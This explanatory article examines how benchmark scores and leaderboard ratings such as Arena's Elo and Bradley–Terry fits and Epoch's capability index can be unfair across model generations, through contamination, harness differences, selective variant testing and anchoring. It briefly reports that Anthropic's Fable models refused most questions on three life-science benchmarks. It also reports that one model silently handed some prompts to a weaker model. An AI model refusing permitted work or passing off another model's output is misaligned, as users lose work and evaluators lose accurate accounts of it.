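# Are benchmark ratings fair to later AI models? Timing, contamination and disclosure in frontier comparisons

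## What a rating is and when it is set

AI developers and independent testers compare language models by testing them and publishing the scores. Most of the tests are older than the models being tested. A company that releases a model in September will report its scores on question sets from that spring or from several years earlier. It will list them beside the scores of competing models, which were often tested with different software and different limits. Customers and investors read these results as a ranking. Whether the ranking is fair to the newest model or the older ones depends on what the scores measure and how much about the comparison was already fixed when the new model was released.

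### Scores, ratings and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) similarly defines it as one or more datasets paired with a metric, but adds that a research community must adopt the pairing as a common framework for comparison.

A model's score on a benchmark is the share of tasks it passes. If Model A solves 62 of 100 mathematics problems and Model B solves 70, their scores are 62% and 70%, and neither score depends on the other model. A rating instead places a model relative to others on a common scale. If people see one answer from each model, without names, and prefer B's answer in 60 cases out of 100, the Elo system, which comes from chess, rates B about 70 points above A. Only the gap is meaningful, so adding 500 points to both ratings would not affect the comparison.

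A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score or rating. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks them by ratings it computes from users' votes between two anonymous answers. In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. A seven-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 51%, and the site advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties. It also warns that the votes reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

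Suppose Model B comes out a year after Model A. Each has a training cutoff, the date after which no new material entered its training data. If somebody posted the 100 problems online between A's cutoff and B's, only B could have been trained on them. Researchers call such exposure contamination. Each model also takes the test inside a harness, the software, prompts, tools and limits around it, and B's harness may include a calculator that A's did not. B's developer may also have built five variants of the model, tested them all and released the one that scored 70%. A reader who sees only the two scores, 62% and 70%, cannot detect any of these differences.

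### A launch from start to finish

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 left an unusually full record of the order in which these things happen.

The benchmark usually comes out before the model. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out, was released in March 2026, according to a blog post on the launch by the programmer Willison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers gives a later date, 30 April 2026, as the model's training data cutoff. Anything people posted about ARC-AGI-3 in its first weeks could therefore have entered the training data, though the dates alone do not show that it did.

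Training produces many versions of a model. Anthropic documented Claude Fable 5.1, Astra's rival, two days before Astra's launch. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, but reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Developers can also test unreleased variants with the public. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a developer to enter several variants under anonymous labels. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each, shares the results privately with the developer and then removes the variant.

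The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and four models from Anthropic and Google. Many of the rivals' scores are missing. OpenAI explains some of the gaps, saying it left Anthropic's Fable models out of three life-science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. It also states that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", effort being the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The table also shows Astra trailing Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (57.2% to 65.0%), and on the Intelligence Index, a weighted composite of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (61.2 to 65.7).

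Outside results came out the same day. ARC Prize, the foundation that built ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra twice and reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, a bare-bones setup that is identical for all models and in which each model chooses what to write down for later turns. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's launch table reported the 99.9% score, with a footnote on the harness.

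OpenAI revised its launch post for Astra within hours. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post. Astra's rate of hallucination, or false output presented as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78% and had risen to 83% when Forlini wrote; a later version of the post shows 87.8% again. Some edits raised competitors' scores, such as Fable 5.1's score on a health benchmark, which rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact snapshot, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, a benchmark researcher at the company Snorkel AI, found such late changes unsurprising but wanted a norm that companies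 report what they changed.

The index itself also changed. The launch table used version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had released on 6 August. The firm replaced that version on 4 September, the day after the launch, and replaced it again within days. The two models were 4.5 points apart in the launch table. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported both at 53, on a different mix of tests.

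### What "set before release" can mean

Someone who objects that a model's rating was fixed before the model came out may mean any of three situations, which need different remedies.

A model may be rated on a scale that was set before it existed. Artificial Analysis rates models on professional tasks by having a panel of judges compare their work in pairs. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is held at 1600, which keeps ratings comparable from month to month. A new model's rating comes from comparisons with models already on the scale. This can favour a later model that is strong where earlier ones were weak, and it can harm one whose progress is on tasks too hard for anybody to have included.

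If the benchmark was public while the developer was still collecting training data, the later model may gain from having seen the questions or discussions of them. It may also lose if the best models already score so close to the maximum that it has no room to show an improvement, or if readers suspect a leak and discount an honest result. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned that Astra may have been exposed to the old flaws, OpenAI built a second version using 20 flaws from June to August 2026, all later than Astra's cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version. The drop suggests that exposure may have helped, but it does not measure how much. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the new set may be harder.

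A result may also belong to a different version of the model. In April 2025, the Arena entry for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be an experimental variant. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly released version. An inherited result is too high for the released model if the variant was better at the test, and too low if the developer improved the model after the test. Under Arena's current rules, a rating from before release is preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. A developer that wants a rating listed at launch through early access must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

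The extent of the practice at Meta is disputed. Meta denied inflating its results. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Four conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison between an earlier and a later model is fair to the extent that both were tested on the same tasks under the same conditions, both had the same prior exposure to those tasks, and their developers had the same freedom to choose which results appear.

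Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tasks. Anthropic had reported Fable 5.1's result on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, using modified tasks and modified grading. OpenAI declined to use those settings for the Claude scores in its own table. For BenchCAD, the same table included Claude scores that reflect three modifications, which OpenAI marked with a footnote.

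Differences in test conditions can be larger than differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports both scores and compares the gap with the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers present as meaningful advances. The harness made a larger difference in the Astra launch. The widely repeated comparison on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the technology site's own earlier coverage, pointed out that the like-for-like result was 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous improvement.

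A comparison can be fair without running every model in one neutral harness. ARC Prize uses one of its two results to compare models through the same interface, and the other to show how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Either result allows a fair comparison if all the models in the table get the same treatment. Sometimes it is unclear which model produced a score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5 in which the system refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so part of the score reported for Fable came from Opus.

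A model's prior exposure to a benchmark depends on when the benchmark came out, when the model's training data ends, and whether the questions were kept secret. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.1, about two months after Astra's, so a benchmark released in May could be in Fable 5.1's training data but not in Astra's. Testers can reduce this difference by withholding questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on its semi-private and private task sets, to limit contamination. Both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results come from the semi-private set, which makes the benchmark's release in March less of a concern. But withholding tasks also makes the other conditions harder to check, because readers can't inspect the tasks.

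Arena and its critics disagree over developers' freedom to choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best can get a higher rating through luck as well as quality. Arena replied, in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that any developer may submit as many variants as Arena has the capacity to test, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more. This gives every developer the same right, but a small laboratory with one model to enter benefits from it much less than Meta does.

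### Why fix a test in advance?

Nobody can shape a test to fit a model's result if the test exists before the model does. When Artificial Analysis settled version 4.1.1 of its index in August, it had no published Astra score to accommodate, and OpenAI could not pick the weights. This makes Astra's deficit on that version credible. The later tie is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave sound grounds for the first change. The old index included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that had become saturated, meaning the best scores were so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separated the models. OpenAI's launch table supports this, with all six models scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, reports that repeated runs of GPQA on the same model vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so much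 of that spread could be noise. Artificial Analysis also described the update as an early part of a larger revision it was already preparing. Still, readers have to take these reasons on trust, which the August version did not require.

Whether a choice was made "in advance" also depends on the model. OpenAI described its ARC-AGI-3 harness settings five weeks before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so it did not invent the harness for that launch. But it wrote the article after GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled its staff, and it chose the settings after Sol's result was published, though before Astra's.

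A fixed test is weak because everyone can prepare for it, even without cheating. According to Lambert, laboratories use around 50 priority evaluations to guide their work and do not disclose which public benchmarks they optimised for and which they kept aside as a check. Scores on the optimised benchmarks then rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a benchmark as losing validity both as models improve and as their exposure to it grows. By that account, an old benchmark misleads most about the newest models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

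Testers can keep part of the advantage without the weakness by announcing the rules early and hiding the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis took a step in this direction with version 4.3 of its index, which gives evaluations with private tasks or answers 45% of the weight, up from 40%. Developers can still study the material for the other 55% beforehand, and the public has to trust whoever holds the private questions to keep them from every developer.

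## Rating a new model against earlier ones

Arena's users write their own prompts, so it has no question set to keep secret. Its comparisons between old and new models depend on the calculation that turns votes into ratings. A model that Arena retired in 2024 and one that it added last week can both have ratings even if no user ever saw their answers side by side. Arena then infers the gap between their ratings from votes on matchups involving other models.

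### How Elo works

Elo starts with a prediction. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has the rating R_B, A's expected result is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected result of 0.5. If B is 100 points above A, B's expected result is 0.64 and A's is 0.36. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

After each game, both ratings move towards the actual result:

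new R_A = old R_A + K × (actual result − E_A)

The constant K sets how far a single game can move a rating. With K = 32 and B rated 100 points ahead of A, a win for B moves 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, from A to B. A win for A moves 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, from B to A. As long as B keeps winning 64% of the games, these gains and losses balance and the gap stays near 100, though each game still moves it.

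This suits chess, where players improve and decline and recent games should count for more, but it suited Arena less well. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, a post by the research group that then ran the site, reports that the early ratings varied considerably. A large K let new models climb quickly but made all the ratings less stable. The group first tried shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and calculating Elo ratings for each. This gave steady ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide.

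### The move to Bradley–Terry

In December 2023 LMSYS replaced Elo with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one fixed strength. LMSYS fits the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable. The predicted win rate for any pair still comes from the Elo formula, but the order of the votes no longer matters. LMSYS explained that it had every vote on every model, so it didn't need a method that updates one game at a time, and that most of the models were static, so there were no changes in strength to track.

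*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes a trade-off between two kinds of rating. An Elo rating updates with every vote, so it adapts when conditions change but never converges. A rating fitted to all the votes at once doesn't adapt, but it converges on the model's true strength, if there is one. The fitted rating is usually better for comparisons across time, because a retired model's Elo rating stays wherever its last few games left it. But a fitted rating works only if a model has a single strength that holds for all voters, prompts and opponents.

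### What the fit takes for granted

*The Leaderboard Illusion* lists three assumptions behind a Bradley–Terry rating. First, the votes on each model must be an unbiased sample of its performance. A developer violates this assumption by testing several private variants and publishing only the best. Second, strength must be transitive, so if C beats B and B beats A, C should beat A. Third, the comparisons must form a connected network, so that a chain of votes links every model to every other.

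Retiring old models can break the chain of comparisons that links them to new ones. Suppose A and B were compared with each other 1,000 times in 2024 and then retired, and C and D have been compared with each other 1,000 times since. The votes determine the gap between A and B and the gap between C and D, but not the gap between the two pairs. Adding 500 points to both C and D would fit the votes equally well.

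A few votes between older and newer models may not be enough. If the newer model won all of them, a larger rating gap would always fit the votes better, so no finite rating would be best. For finite ratings to exist, each group must have at least one win over the other however the models are split in two, a condition that *The Leaderboard Illusion* takes from a 1957 proof by Ford. Software may still produce a rating when this condition isn't met. The formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues use includes a penalty on large values, which ensures a unique answer. If no votes connected the generations, the penalty alone would determine the gap between them.

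By April 2025 Arena had officially retired 47 models, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted another 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles without any notice. The paper also simulates how removing a model can distort the ranking, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Battles began mostly with the first kind and shifted towards the second. When D was removed halfway through, B and C came out too high in the final ranking, and A and D too low. The win rates were assumed, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on the real site.

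In July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to votes on models with fewer battles. According to Arena's policy, this keeps ratings unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. That is reasonable for pairs of models that are rarely compared, but weighting can't supply votes for pairs that were never compared. It also can't show how models compared on 2024 prompts would perform on 2026 prompts.

### How a new model can lower an old rating

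A model's rating can change even when the network is connected and none of the models change. If model A's rating is fixed at 0 and model B beats A in 64% of their votes, B's rating is 100. A new model, C, then beats B in 64% of their votes. If strengths add up as the Bradley–Terry model requires, C's rating should be 200 and C should beat A 76% of the time. But C beats A only 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 147 points.

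No three ratings can match all of these results. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings are about 83 for B and 166 for C.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted with B at 100, C at 200 | Predicted with B at 83, C at 166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| C against B | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| C against A | 70% | 76% | 72% |

B has lost 17 points although its answers and its record against A have not changed. A reader comparing the new table with the old one might conclude that B had got worse.

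Retiring a model can also change the ratings of others. If A had been retired before C arrived, nobody would have compared the two. C would be rated 200, which is 34 points higher than with A present, and B would still be rated 100. On a leaderboard with hundreds of models, a single newcomer has much less effect, but a generation of newcomers with the same pattern could move the older ratings noticeably. Such a pattern is plausible because a weak model's answer to an easy prompt may be as good as a strong one's, so a strong model's win rate may stop rising as its opponents get weaker.

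### What an anchor does

Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so the scale's overall level has to be chosen. The usual way is to keep one model, the anchor, at the same rating whenever the others are recalculated. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* holds Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at 1114 in its graphs of ratings over time. Without an anchor, all the ratings could rise or fall together between two dates for no meaningful reason.

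The choice of anchor affects which model appears to have changed. In the example above, A was fixed at 0 and B fell to 83. If B is fixed at 100 instead, A rises from 0 to 17 and C is at 183. If the average of A and B is fixed at 50, A rises to about 8 and B falls to about 92. B leads A by 83 points in all three cases. Comparisons should therefore use the gaps between models and ignore the movement of any single rating.

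Arena's ratings for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, had a different problem, in that a model's rating fell when its competitors improved. These ratings are based on users' sessions rather than votes between two answers. Arena explains that it assigns models to sessions at random and records signals such as whether the user marked the task as a success. It then estimates how much better each model does than a baseline, typically an even mix of the models in the pool, giving recent sessions more weight. For example, a model that succeeds in 60% of sessions is 10 points above a pool that averages 50%, but only 5 points above one that averages 55%.

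Arena changed this on 18 November 2026. It wrote in that day's changelog entry, reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), that index and signal scores are now "anchored to a set of established models", "so a model's score doesn't drop just because the field average changes". Arena's page on the method gives the same date. A set of anchors is safer than one, since an oddity in a single model has less effect on the scale. However, the changelog entry doesn't name the models, and an outsider would need their names to check how stable they are.

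### What an anchor cannot correct

An anchor fixes one point on the scale. It does not fix the conditions under which people vote, and these change.

Arena voters have become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models whose versions did not change. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. "Both bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the trend, which also appeared within the same voters over time.

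Ratings depend mainly on which answer people prefer, and these preferences were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that had a winner, with no trend. The evidence is weaker for 2023, when there were few votes and the stronger model's share fell by several points before levelling off. These results favour ratings over approval rates for comparing models across time. The average rating of the models in use rose by 245 points over the period, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was about the same at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

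Stricter voters could still affect ratings through how ties are counted. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose a leaderboard treats "both are bad" the same way, and the share of votes with a winner falls from 64% to 50% while the stronger model keeps winning two-thirds of them. The gap between the two models would shrink from about 75 points to about 58. Fixing one model's rating at 1114 would not prevent this, because the distances between ratings would still shrink. A better remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the pool and have current voters judge them. When Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models to estimate each month's shift in strictness and subtracted it, the average trend in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

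The mix of prompts also changes. English made up more than 80% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 and little more than half by January 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had little chance to benefit from that increase.

The effect of changing opponents is hard to separate from other influences on a rating. When LMSYS moved to Bradley–Terry, it stopped pooling two versions of GPT-4 and found that the March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. That 49-point gap corresponds to a 57% win rate for the older version, which had left Arena in June and so had not been compared with models added later. LMSYS considered three explanations: the users or their prompts had changed, the missing comparisons had made the ratings unfair,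 or people really did prefer the older version. It put the older version back and collected 1,000 new votes, in which the model still did well. This evidence, which recalculating the old votes could not have provided, made it more likely that people really did prefer the older version.

Finally, a leaderboard may adjust for style. People tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers, so Arena developed a version of its ratings that estimates the effect of style separately from the model's strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms to the Bradley–Terry fit for the difference in length between the two answers and for differences in their use of headings, bold text and lists. The length term is the difference in tokens (words or parts of words) divided by the combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers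 of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

After adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had a far larger effect than formatting. But Li and colleagues warn that length may be linked to quality, since an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, and the adjustment cannot fully separate the two. Adjusted and unadjusted ratings measure different things, so a higher rating after adjustment does not mean that the model has improved.

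### How Arena's ratings have moved

LMArena released 140,000 conversations dating from 17 April to 25 July 2025, a period in which it also introduced a new interface. The shares of coding prompts and hard prompts were substantially larger than in earlier data. The share of instruction-following prompts was smaller, mostly because LMArena had changed the model that sorts prompts into categories. Ratings in that category from before and after the change are therefore based on different sets of prompts.

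The new interface, which let users continue a conversation after voting, had a larger effect. Arena would bring in two new models and give both the winning answer from the previous round as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results declined much less in the second round if the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. So these ratings moved partly because the website changed. The effect of style, by contrast, was fairly stable.

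Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records many smaller changes, some of which altered existing ratings. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In October 2025 it narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new rule to old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though the model had been listed since June.

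Arena made a more substantial change in May 2026, when it began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into battles. These battles tend to involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier part of the chat was with a model from the same company, so it added a correction for each bias to the fit. It also planned to add votes from March to May retroactively, and warned that the ratings of models active in those months might shift slightly.

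Arena has also redefined some of its agent measures. Until 30 September 2026, it measured steerability only by whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model therefore had more chances to pass if it made more mistakes, and earned no credit if it made none. The new definition covers every turn that Arena can judge. This is fairer to the newest models, which need fewer corrections, but a steerability rating from August is not comparable with one from October. Arena said it would publish recalculated ratings for earlier dates, which is the right way to fix this.

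### Rankings that depend on a few votes or entrants

Even under constant conditions, the order of the top models can be fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 Turbo with another at the top. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th.

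This is a worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result shows that the gap at the top was small. Huang and colleagues found similar fragility in professional basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the leading team. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes. A new model that leads by a few points may be no better than the one it replaced, but the finding casts little doubt on a lead of 100 points.

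A model's rating can depend as much on which other models are entered as on the votes. Some leaderboards rank models by their average win rate against all the others. Perlitz and colleagues (2024), cited by Huang and colleagues, showed that a developer could exploit this method by entering many slightly weaker copies of its model. Suppose model X beats model Y on four of ten tasks and loses on the other six, so X's win rate is 40% and Y's is 60%. If X's developer then enters four copies that are slightly worse than X on every task but still beat Y on the same four, X's average win rate rises to 88%, while Y's stays at 60%.

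Bradley–Terry ratings resist this better because they account for each opponent's strength, but they can still be distorted when the model fits badly. If two exact copies of A are added to the earlier example, with the same results and equal votes on every pair, B rises from 83 to about 90 and C falls from 166 to about 159. The gap between B and C shrinks by 14 points, even though the copies add no new information about either. Weighting each pair equally does not prevent this, since the example already does so.

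The worst case for any single rating scale is a cycle. If B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each 64% of the time, a fit to all three pairs gives the models equal ratings. If A retires before C arrives, C ends up 200 points above A, even though A would usually beat it. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, cite earlier evidence that when testers compare every model with one fixed opponent, cyclic preferences can make the ranking depend on which opponent they use. They recommend comparing each model with many opponents instead.

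Kargi and Salinas also tested AI judges, which many leaderboards use. The eight judges they tested usually ranked 55 models from Arena in nearly the same order as human voters did. However, the judges' ratings differed from the human ones by 28 to 63 points on average, depending on the judge, and the gaps between strong and weak models were too wide. Kargi and Salinas reduced the average error to 17.9 points by accounting for how strongly a judge preferred an answer. Without such a correction, a gap measured by an AI judge is not comparable with one measured by human votes.

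### Deciding whether two ratings are comparable

Someone comparing an old rating with a new one can use the following checks. The first two need only the leaderboard and its changelog, while the later ones need data on individual votes.

1. Confirm that both ratings come from the same leaderboard and category, with the same treatment of style and the same kind of judge. If they don't, the numbers are on different scales and there is no point in subtracting one from the other.

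2. Take both ratings from the same calculation. If the old rating comes from a saved page or a launch announcement, replace it with the model's current rating. If the leaderboard no longer lists the model, it may be possible to fit both models together from published votes. LMArena has released the software it uses for this, Arena-Rank, though it publishes only part of its data.

3. Check what connects the two models. Direct votes are best, followed by a large number of shared opponents, with wins and losses on both sides. If the only connection is through one or two models, treat the gap as provisional.

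4. Compare the dates of the votes with the changelog. If the old model collected all its votes before a major change in the interface, the prompts or the rules for counting votes, its rating describes how it did under the earlier conditions.

5. Where the models or their close relatives did meet, compare the actual win rate with the one that the ratings predict. In the example above these were 70% and 72% once all three pairs had been fitted together. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, quote the actual win rate.

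6. Look at the uncertainty. Arena now publishes a rank spread for each model, the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow, and counts two models as tied if their spreads overlap. The intervals cover chance variation in the votes but not changes in voters or prompts, so for models from different years the true uncertainty is larger.

7. If the comparison fails any of these checks and the decision matters, run the old model again, as LMSYS did with GPT-4. A thousand direct votes between two closely matched models will fix the gap to within about 22 points either way. If the old model is no longer available, give each rating with its date and don't calculate a difference.

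## Question sets calibrated on earlier models

Benchmarks with fixed questions leave the same gap between generations as Arena's votes do. The language models of 2019 would score 0% on FrontierMath, and today's best models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Testers can't compare the two groups with either benchmark alone, so they have to estimate how hard each benchmark is and put all the benchmarks on one scale. Most of the evidence about difficulty comes from the models that took a benchmark first, so their results affect how much credit a later model gets.

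### Estimating difficulty from scores

The research group Epoch AI maintains a widely used scale of this kind. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one measure for comparing models over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which resembles item response theory, a set of techniques from educational testing. These techniques estimate the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions from the same table of results. Epoch's version uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

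score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 should score σ(−1.6), or 17%, and GPT-5 should score σ(2.6), or 93%. If the difficulty were 0, both would score above 99%. If it were 5, both would score about 0%. A single benchmark can therefore separate models only within a limited range of capability.

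The fit covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but used only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. As with Arena's votes, it relies on chains of overlapping results to fill the gaps. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to connect the rest. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used consistent settings. Others came from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models, and the method cannot separate the effect of a better harness from that of a better model.

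### Fixing the zero and the unit

In Epoch's formula, different sets of values can predict exactly the same scores, which statisticians call an identifiability problem. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference C − D. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves them unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit.

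On Arena, only the zero point is arbitrary, because the Elo formula sets the scale by defining a 400-point lead as odds of ten to one. Ho and colleagues set both the zero point and the scale by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The public index uses the same approach with different units.

Refitting the scale can still change the values of older models. Suppose new data suggest that WinoGrande is 10% steeper relative to the other benchmarks. WinoGrande's slope is fixed at 1, so the other slopes shrink and every capability grows by 10%. GPT-4 moves from 1.60 to 1.76 and GPT-5 from 2.65 to about 2.92, though neither model has been retested. A reader who compared GPT-4's old value with GPT-5's new one would overstate the gap by about a quarter.

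Ratios between gaps avoid this problem. Ho and colleagues suggest using the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit. The model o1-mini, at 2.16, was about halfway between the two, and it would stay there if the scale's zero point or unit changed.

The choice of anchor made little difference to Ho and colleagues' results, and the choice of benchmarks did not greatly affect the overall trend. They estimated that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year. When they refitted the scale 100 times with random benchmarks left out, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence for the trend, but it is less reassuring about the value estimated for a single model with scores on only four benchmarks.

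### Why new benchmarks look too hard

A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate while every model scores near zero on it. Suppose the best model so far has a capability of 2 and scores 1.8%. A difficulty of 4 with a slope of 2 predicts that score, and so does a difficulty of 3 with a slope of 4. A weaker model, at 1.5, should score 0.7% in the first case and 0.2% in the second, a difference of about one question on a 200-question benchmark.

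| Model's capability | Predicted score if difficulty is 4 and slope is 2 | Predicted score if difficulty is 3 and slope is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 12% | 50% |

The two estimates diverge only when a much stronger model arrives. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on those benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve.

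This error favours the first model to do well. If the scale puts the benchmark's difficulty at 4, a model that scores 50% appears to have a capability of 4. If the true difficulty is 3, that is one unit too high, or nearly two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. The model's results on other benchmarks would lower its estimated capability, and a refit would then lower the benchmark's difficulty. The refit would also change the estimates for older models. On this benchmark alone, a score of 0.7% implies a capability of 1.5 under the first estimate and about 1.75 under the second. A new model's position on the scale is therefore provisional until several models have scored well above zero on the benchmarks that determine it.

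### Difficulty depends on who was tested

A difficulty estimated from models' results describes how hard the benchmark was for those models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, examined this question by question, using 30 models and 35,550 questions. Their method rates a question as harder when competent models fail it, and a model as more competent when it solves difficult questions. They repeat the calculation until both sets of values settle.

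Estimates from only the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with estimates from all 30 models, compared with 0.78 for only the proprietary models. Both groups are among the 30, so some agreement is inevitable. Mixing small, medium and large models reduced extreme errors by 83% compared with using models of similar size. Benchmark builders who calibrate questions on three leading models from one year are using the kind of narrow group that produces the worst estimates.

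Rating models on a single scale also assumes that the same tasks are hard for all of them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better. Adding programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's position even if the models stayed the same. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

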